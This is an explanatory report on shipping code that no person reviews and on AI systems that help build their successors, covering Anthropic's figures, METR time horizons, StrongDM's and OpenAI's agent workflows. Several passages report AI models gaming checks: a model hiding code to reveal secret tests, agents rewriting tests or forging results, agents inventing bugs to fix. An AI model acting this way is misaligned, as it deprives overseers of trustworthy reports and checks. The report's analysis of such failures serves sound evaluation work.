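# Software engineering without human review, and AI systems that build their successors: what has been demonstrated and what is speculation

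## What do "no human review" and "AI building its successor" mean?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps. A programmer gives it a task in ordinary English, and it works for minutes or hours before returning a result. These agents spread through professional software work in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's code base as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026.

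Some teams have stopped reading the code their agents write and rely on automated checks before shipping it. AI companies also now give agents a growing share of the work of building the next model, which raises the prospect of an AI system that designs and trains its successor without any person. People discuss both as autonomy, but each removes people from a different part of the work. A team that ships unread code can still decide every feature itself, and a laboratory could in principle have people read every line of code while AI systems choose the research.

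### The path of a small change

Suppose a customer reports that the export button in an accounting program does nothing. The report waits in a queue until someone on the team reads it, agrees that the fault is real and worth fixing now, and assigns it. This step is a human gate, a point where work stops until a person approves it.

The programmer who takes the job works on a separate copy of the code. The button fails because it still calls a function by its old name, which a colleague changed last week. The programmer changes one line, adds a short test that presses the button and checks that a file appears, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. The pull request shows the old line next to the new one, in a view called a diff. Opening it also starts automatic checks, in which a server builds the program with the change, runs the whole test suite and scans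 for known security faults. If a test fails, the change goes back to the programmer without anyone having to make a decision.

The next step is code review. A colleague reads the diff and looks for problems that tests tend to miss, such as whether the exported file could include another customer's records or whether the next programmer will understand the fix. Nobody can merge the change into the product until the colleague approves it. A team that works with "no human review" removes this human approval. After the merge, the team releases the new version to customers. Some teams also require a person to approve each release, while others release automatically. Monitoring software records errors in the running product, and those errors join the queue as new requests.

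An agent can do the programmer's part of this from start to finish. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes the same process with agents and argues that nearly every step now takes almost no effort. Review is the exception because it requires human judgment, and the effort it takes is why teams are tempted to drop it.

A second AI system can also review the code, so "reviewed" no longer implies that a person read it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. People at Anthropic also review code, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck.

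"No human review" therefore means only that no person reads the change before it merges. A person may still have chosen the task and may still approve the release. Even when a project formally requires review, the person who approves the diff may not have read it.

### Shapiro's levels, from autocomplete to the dark factory

Software teams work in many ways, from typing every line themselves to reading none of the code. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro put these ways of working on a scale in a post titled *The Five Levels*. He modelled it on the levels of driving automation that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, created in 2013. The scale has six levels despite the title, because the numbering starts at zero. Shapiro had seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI for coding and thought that each had moved through the same levels. The programmer Willison (2026) summarised the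 levels in *The Five Levels*, a note on Shapiro's post, and Phoenix added some detail about the working day at each in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

| Level | Shapiro's image | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Suggests snippets | Approves every character |
| 1 | Coding intern | Writes routine, unimportant pieces | Reviews all of it |
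| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the person as a partner | Still reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Writes most of the code | Reviews code full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Builds from written specifications | Writes the specifications, leaves for hours, checks whether the tests pass |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Turns specifications into software | Designs the system of agents and tests; reads no code |

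At level 3, an agent fixes the export button and a person reads the one-line diff. At level 4, the person writes down what an export should produce, leaves the agent to work, and checks the next morning whether the tests passed. At level 5, nobody looks at the change.

The name of the top level comes from manufacturing. According to Osmani, Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run factories with the lights off since 2001 because machines do not need light to see. In the software version, Osmani writes, "code ships that no human has read, verified only by other machines". Willison's example is the AI team at the software company StrongDM. People on such a team are still busy, but they work on the tests, tools and simulations around the agents.

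Shapiro's scale is a practitioner's sketch, and its upper levels are hard to tell apart. The Level 5 Engineer's *The Map I Didn't Know I Needed*, a newsletter post, describes the code at level 4 as a black box, and Shapiro used the same phrase for level 5. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is clearer, because at level 4 people no longer routinely read diffs. The newsletter also puts almost everyone at level 3 or below, and Shapiro at level 4, though this is an impression and not a count. Phoenix usefully corrects the scale by assigning the level to the repository, the store of code for one project, rather than to the programmer or the model. On that view, the same person could work at level 5 on an internal tool with excellent tests and at level 3 on the billing system.

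### The work of building a model

At each of these levels, someone supplies the specification. Anthropic describes how its employees' tasks become more open-ended as they gain experience. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A dark factory can fix the button without anyone reading the code, but an AI system that built its own successor would also have to decide what to build.

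Those decisions concern a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Such a model is largely a huge set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model does well on its data and tasks. Much of the work happens outside that computation. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes staff adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing the outputs of different models and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware.

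The research group Epoch AI tried to list all the work in AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides that work into six phases with more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, the US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Some tasks that fit the phases appear in Epoch AI's post. Others come from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran in July 2025.

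| Phase | Example task |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which research ideas get computing time |
| Design | Plan an experiment that would show whether an idea works |
| Build | Write the code for the experiment |
| Run | Watch a training run and restore it when something goes wrong |
| Analyze | Interpret an unexpected result |
| Communicate | Write a memo with the main findings |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. At 0, the AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves, and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The scale resembles Shapiro's but rates single tasks, so a laboratory could score 5 on writing experiment code and 1 on choosing experiments. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list of human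 tasks may fit AI researchers badly. For example, they might not need memos if they share findings some other way.

The phases differ greatly in how much time they take. Researchers interviewed for an earlier Epoch AI study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, described creating hypotheses and planning research as vital, but these took relatively little of a project's time. AI could therefore take over most of the working hours in AI research while people still made almost all the decisions. For this reason, forecasters usually treat software engineering separately from research taste, which is judgment about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

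Authors also differ on what "building AI" includes. Epoch AI's list covers the research workflow of an AI company. Toner and colleagues include designing and manufacturing better hardware, to the extent that it improves AI. They also point out that a company must raise money, hire people and obtain chips. An AI system could run every phase in the table and still depend on people for all of this work.

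### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for AI that improves AI over repeated generations. Companies and commentators apply the term to situations that have little in common.

In the loosest usage, "AI building its successor" means that AI helps researchers build the next model. Willison defines RSI this way, as AI systems that "help train their successors". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was using this broad sense when he called RSI "a present phenomenon" (quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*). Few people dispute that AI helps in this way, but observers disagree about how significant the help is. Toner and colleagues report that some see the beginning of a feedback loop, while others see another advance in software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming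 languages. Yang, a researcher whom Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed, does not call this practice RSI at all, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and the AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

In a stronger usage, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction. Anthropic describes three possible futures and thinks the evidence points to this one, in which AI development becomes "substantially automated" and people set research directions and judge the results. Progress could become much faster, but the human part would limit it, a constraint engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI cut the time for nine tenths of a project to zero and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole project would be only ten times faster.

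The strongest sense of "AI building its successor" is a closed loop, in which AI systems carry out every step of building a better successor, including the decisions, without needing a person, and the successor then does the same. A model that built one better model unaided would not meet this definition if that successor needed human help to build the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the closed loop in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as a person telling the system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing so completely autonomously. Anthropic's assessment in June 2026 was "We are not there yet". A closed loop would need at least enough computing power and a reliable way for the AI to judge its own work. People could still be involved, and Anthropic expects that they would move to oversight and verification.

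None of these usages requires a model to rewrite itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from "hard RSI", in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps the same memories and goals. The kind of closed loop that Clark and Anthropic describe needs only easy RSI.

The idea of AI building its successor is older than any of the companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain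 to people how they can control it, a condition that later quotations often leave out.

### Demonstrated, estimated, planned, speculative

Claims about unread code and self-building AI rest on evidence of four kinds, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A capability counts as demonstrated when someone has done it and published the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The result holds for a well-specified task, meaning one whose goal and measure of success were set beforehand. Anthropic cautions that the figure is not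 a speed-up of real training.

An estimate is an inference from indirect data. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The survey recorded what employees believed about their output and did not measure the same work done with and without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

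Plans are goals that an organisation has announced. For example, Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The date is evidence of what the company intends to do, but little evidence that it can.

Speculative claims rest only on a model or an extrapolation. For example, a simple forecast model from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, projects that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, writes that METR "estimates" this. The figure comes from carrying present trends forward for six years, whereas the survey at Anthropic asked about work that people had already done.

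## How much do people still check when agents write the code?

In supervised agentic coding, an engineer describes a problem to an agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and checks the agent's work before it merges. This is roughly level 3 on Shapiro's scale. While the agent works, the engineer may watch, start other sessions, correct the agent, or take over. Anthropic quotes one employee as saying it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself".

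People still set the goal but often leave the method to the agent. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The investigation took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

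### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code. People typed less than the remaining fifth, because it includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that the tracking missed. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much of the code people read.

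Output per engineer has risen too. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents began to work longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day as in 2024.

Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A line count goes up when an agent writes thirty lines where ten would do. It also counts urgent work the same as work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four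 years, but Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the company did not save four years of wages. The median estimate in the company's survey of its research staff, about four times, is half the ratio of the line counts.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model reviews each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Using a model makes it possible to score many sessions, but the model may share the agent's blind spots, and a fault that the engineer also missed can pass as a success. The rate also changes with the kind of work people bring to Claude. Even at face value, about one in four of these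 open-ended sessions failed or needed a correction, with an engineer there to notice.

### Why review became the bottleneck

Reading code has not sped up the way writing it has. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes. If everyone now merges 8 times as many lines, reading the same share of them at the same speed would take the whole working day. The team can let changes wait, read them less carefully, or give some of the reading to a machine. Anthropic has run into this bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict, and already gives some of the reading to its automated Claude reviewer. The pressure extends well beyond Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

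The best evidence for that reviewer is Anthropic's test on past changes, in which the reviewer found about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents. Engineers and the checks of the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the test cannot show that the reviewer could replace people, because it includes none of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and Claude might have missed some of those. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, each of which someone has to investigate, or how many changes a person still reads closely.

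Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human-written code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. If they are right, the case for reading every line is weaker, though it still depends on how often an agent fails when nobody steps in.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times,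 METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^β)

Here *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate, so it is always shorter than *H*.

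A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to the task, comparable to a new hire or a freelancer, so an engineer who already knew the code would probably need less than two hours. The most important caveat is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

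The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has grown very quickly. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold growth in a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026),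 writing as a METR employee, recalls a forecast made shortly before the post, in January 2026. It predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. The update contains only a few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

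### Five tasks in a row

A 50% success rate is useful to an engineer who checks every result and throws away the bad ones, but it is far too low for a team that wants to release work without review. If an agent has to complete five tasks in a row, each depending on the one before, and has an independent 50% chance of success at each, the chance that all five succeed is 50% to the fifth power, or about 3%.

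| Success rate on one task | All five succeed | All twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

At an 80% success rate, the higher of the two that METR reports, the agent still fails somewhere in two out of three runs. Even at 99%, a team that merged a hundred changes a week would see at least one faulty change in most weeks.

Retries help only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks close to that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries could help only with the mixed third. They would raise the success rate per task to two thirds and the chance of five successes in a row to about 13%, but only if a checker could reliably identify the successful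 attempts.

Requiring higher reliability also limits agents to much shorter tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which cites a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor. Extending METR's curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. That estimate relies on a fitted curve and a second-hand figure, so it only suggests the scale of the drop. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, in which case the 99% horizon would also double every few months.

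### Why newer models are hard to measure

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough to measure newer models. The test version that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people 8 hours or longer. When a model solves nearly everything, its score depends on those few. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra declined to take the specific number literally. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks help, but paying several experts to spend a week on each one is expensive. Faisal notes that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates.

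Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs. The problem also exists outside evaluations, where a team that relies on tests alone may not know whether its agent solved the problem or found the expected answers.

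Choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The same proportional increase in horizon may also not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

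METR's data are good evidence that time horizons are growing fast, but weaker evidence that a particular model can do a particular week of work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off.

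METR has also started to rely less on a single number. To judge how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, METR (2026) tested it on five hard tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A program scores most of METR's tasks, and passing an automatic test is a lower standard than satisfying the people responsible for the code. In a study published in March, METR (2026) measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. A model reads the report, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes the project's tests for that bug.

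METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what merges into an open-source project, from three of the twelve projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scored 50%.

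Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automatic grader did. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

Maintainers objected to some changes only because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is a nuisance mainly for whoever works on the code next. Other changes broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, and users would notice those failures even if nobody reviewed or read the code. Many attempts that failed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed only on code quality with Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

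The comparison puts the models at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the change. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot pass review. The comparison also favors the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but it nearly vanished when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

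Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so those tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. This seems to have been a small problem in METR's sample. Its maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 bugs and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, and more recent models write better code. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, none did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The tasks were not pull requests, so the result does not update METR's figure of one half.

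Company data suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be for AI to succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which Naam calculates are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's trend would imply. The exact ratios are less reliable than METR's direct test with maintainers because they compare internal records with an extrapolated benchmark score. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

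## Who ships software that no person has read, and how is it checked?

Code can pass a project's tests and still be unfit to merge, so a team that stops reading code needs a better check than ordinary tests. Two teams have described their checks in detail. A team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access a company's computer systems, forbade human review and judges a finished program by how it behaves in situations that the coding agent cannot see in advance. A team at OpenAI made human review optional. It has agents review one another's changes and uses small programs to enforce its design rules.

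### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, formed a three-person AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. Under the team's two rules, given in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must not write code or review it. That puts the team at the top of Shapiro's scale. McCarthy traces the idea to an updated version of Claude 3.5 from October 2024. McCarthy writes that with earlier models, mistakes piled up over a long run until the program broke, but with this one, long runs began to make programs more correct.

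The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agent began to take shortcuts. If a test checks only that a manager can open a payroll file, a function that approves every request will pass, but it will also let everyone else open the file. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

The team's solution was to use scenarios, end-to-end tests written as user stories and usually kept outside the code base, where the coding agent cannot see them. A scenario might describe a new finance employee who asks to join the department's chat channel and should get access to that channel only. McCarthy compares scenarios to the examples that AI researchers hold back from training so they can test a model on data it hasn't seen.

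Much of the team's software contains AI agents, so the same request can produce different results each time. The team replaced pass or fail with a "satisfaction" score, which is the share of observed runs across all scenarios that probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge the runs. If 100 scenarios are run 30 times each and 2,940 of the 3,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 98%. This average can hide a serious fault, because 98% could mean that every scenario has a small chance of failing or that two scenarios fail every time.

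The software managed users' permissions across other companies' services, such as Okta, which handles employee logins, and Slack, a workplace chat program. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and could look like an attack, so the team had agents build working imitations, which it calls digital twins, of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google products.

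Willison saw the twins on a visit in October 2025. The team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build a self-contained program that responds the same way, he explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). Taylor aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the service. If a library written for the real Slack also works with the twin, the twin probably matches Slack in everything that library relies on. The team then compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*.

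This testing costs money because AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. McCarthy writes that a team has room for improvement if it hasn't spent at least $1,000 on tokens per engineer that day. This is a target, and McCarthy does not report what the team spent. Willison estimated that meeting it would cost $20,000 per engineer a month and found the method far less interesting at that price.

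### From a specification to finished code

StrongDM's published descriptions give the following steps:

1. People describe what they want. StrongDM's *The Principles* allows a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program as the starting point. An agent can work alone only if the description settles every important question, and StrongDM's *Shift Work* gives two examples that do. One is the technical standard for HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages, which comes with test suites. The other is an old Java program that the agent must reproduce in Python.
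2. People decide which scenarios the program has to handle and which constraints matter, as StrongDM explains on its company blog.
3. The team's coding agent, Attractor, follows a chart of steps. In the example in StrongDM's *Attractor*, it writes the code, looks for the bottleneck, improves performance and checks the behaviour. At each fork, a language model reads a condition in plain English and chooses the next step.
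4. Simulated users go through the scenarios on the digital twins, and a language model judges the results.
5. The results go back to the agent, which revises the code. The loop repeats until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

McCarthy's account leaves out who decides to release the program, how many customers use it and how often it has failed for them.

*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a guide for other companies written by a member of the team in May, describes a more cautious process. The author prefers a mixed system in which routine changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person. One of the team's examples is a bug-fixing pipeline called "The Exterminator". For the broken export button, it would check whether the report describes a real bug, then try to make the button fail. If it could not, it would leave a note and stop. Otherwise it would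 edit the code, repeating the test after each edit until the button worked. It would then open a pull request with the change, the logs and proof that the button had failed before and worked now.

The guide describes permission to stop as essential, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and then repair it. Agents also sometimes forge test results to show that they have finished, so the guide calls for proof from outside the agent. It also lists ways the system can still fail. A scenario can check the wrong thing, a digital twin can drift from the real service, and the queue can fill with pull requests that nobody really read.

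### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose the finished program passes 3,000 independent runs without a single failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A program that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* runs without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 runs.

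A service that decides 100,000 access requests a day at that failure rate would get 100 of them wrong. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need three million clean runs. StrongDM reports running thousands of scenarios an hour, and at 3,000 an hour that many runs would take about six weeks. Any change to the code in that time would make the earlier runs weaker evidence about the new version.

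The rule also holds only if the runs resemble real use. Running 100 scenarios 30 times each gives 3,000 runs but reveals little about a situation that none of the 100 covers. If the imitation Slack handles deleted channels wrongly, every run repeats the mistake. If the language model that judges the runs misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000.

StrongDM's agent keeps revising the program until the hidden scenarios pass, so each failure gives it a little information about them. The final clean runs are partly a result of that process, and a fair estimate of the failure rate would need scenarios that were not used in the loop.

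Human review gives no guarantee of this kind either, and no reviewer can try thousands of cases an hour. But a person reading the code would notice within seconds that a function always returns yes, while a scenario catches this only if somebody included a user who should be refused.

### What StrongDM published

The public repository for StrongDM's Attractor contains no code. Willison found three documents in it that specify the agent in great detail, and the repository gives a one-line instruction for having any modern coding agent build a version from them. StrongDM lists 18 implementations, in languages from Rust to Scala, including one by McCarthy and one by Taylor. In at least four of them, the developers put back points where a person can be asked to approve the work.

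A second repository, cxdb, does contain code, with about 32,000 lines in three programming languages. The software stores the agents' conversations and the output of their tools. The third, StrongDM's *AttractorBench*, tests whether a coding agent can build a working system from a 2,000-line specification. In late February 2026, StrongDM warned that the benchmark's scores were not yet valid for ranking agents because it didn't know how much the scores varied from run to run.

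These repositories let outsiders copy the method and inspect one of its products, but they don't show how reliable the team's access-control software is, which matters most for a security company. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* singles out the decision to drop human review for such software. That decision also leaves unclear who is legally responsible when unread code fails.

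### OpenAI's million lines

In late August 2025, Ryan Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the internal tools. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository held about a million lines and the team had merged about 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team then grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few people outside the company were testing an early version.

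The million lines include the documentation and tools as well as the product. To read them all, each of the three engineers would have had to read about 3,000 lines every working day. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built the product by hand for comparison. In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Lopopolo recalled that the first month and a half went ten times slower than writing the code personally.

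The start was slow because the agent lacked tools, documents and rules it needed. Whenever Codex failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it. Lopopolo uses the term "harness" for the resulting set of tools, tests, documents and rules around the model.

The documents came first, since Codex can't use an agreement that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head. The team tried putting all its instructions in one large file, but the file left Codex too little room for the task and soon went out of date. It switched to a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans and quality ratings. Automatic checks verify that the documents are current and linked to each other, and an agent regularly looks for any that no longer match the code. When a missing time limit on a network call caused a fault, Lopopolo could tell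 Codex to add the limit and to document that every network call needs one.

The team used automated checks to enforce the product's structure, rather than relying on Codex to follow the documents. It divided each part of the product into layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in one direction only. Linters, programs that check code against rules without running it, reject code that breaks this rule. The team wrote the linters' error messages as instructions that tell Codex how to fix each mistake. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers.

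Codex can also start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it and read its logs. An engineer can ask Codex to make the program start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure the startup time, change the code and try again. When fixing a bug, it records one video of the failure and another after the fix. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

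Codex copied bad patterns in the code along with good ones, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down their preferences as rules, and had agents search for violations in the background and propose corrections. Lopopolo writes that a person can review most of the corrections in under a minute.

In her commentary *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that these measures mostly keep the code tidy and easy to change. She found too little about verifying that the product does what it should, and she notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The videos and test copies partly address her objection, but Codex produces that evidence about its own work, and Lopopolo describes nothing like StrongDM's hidden scenarios.

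### Did people review the code at OpenAI?

According to OpenAI's article, humans "may review pull requests, but aren't required to." Codex reviews its own change first, then requests reviews from other agents, revises the change until those agents approve it, and often merges it itself. Lopopolo writes that the team has moved almost all review to agents, but does not give the share of changes that a person read.

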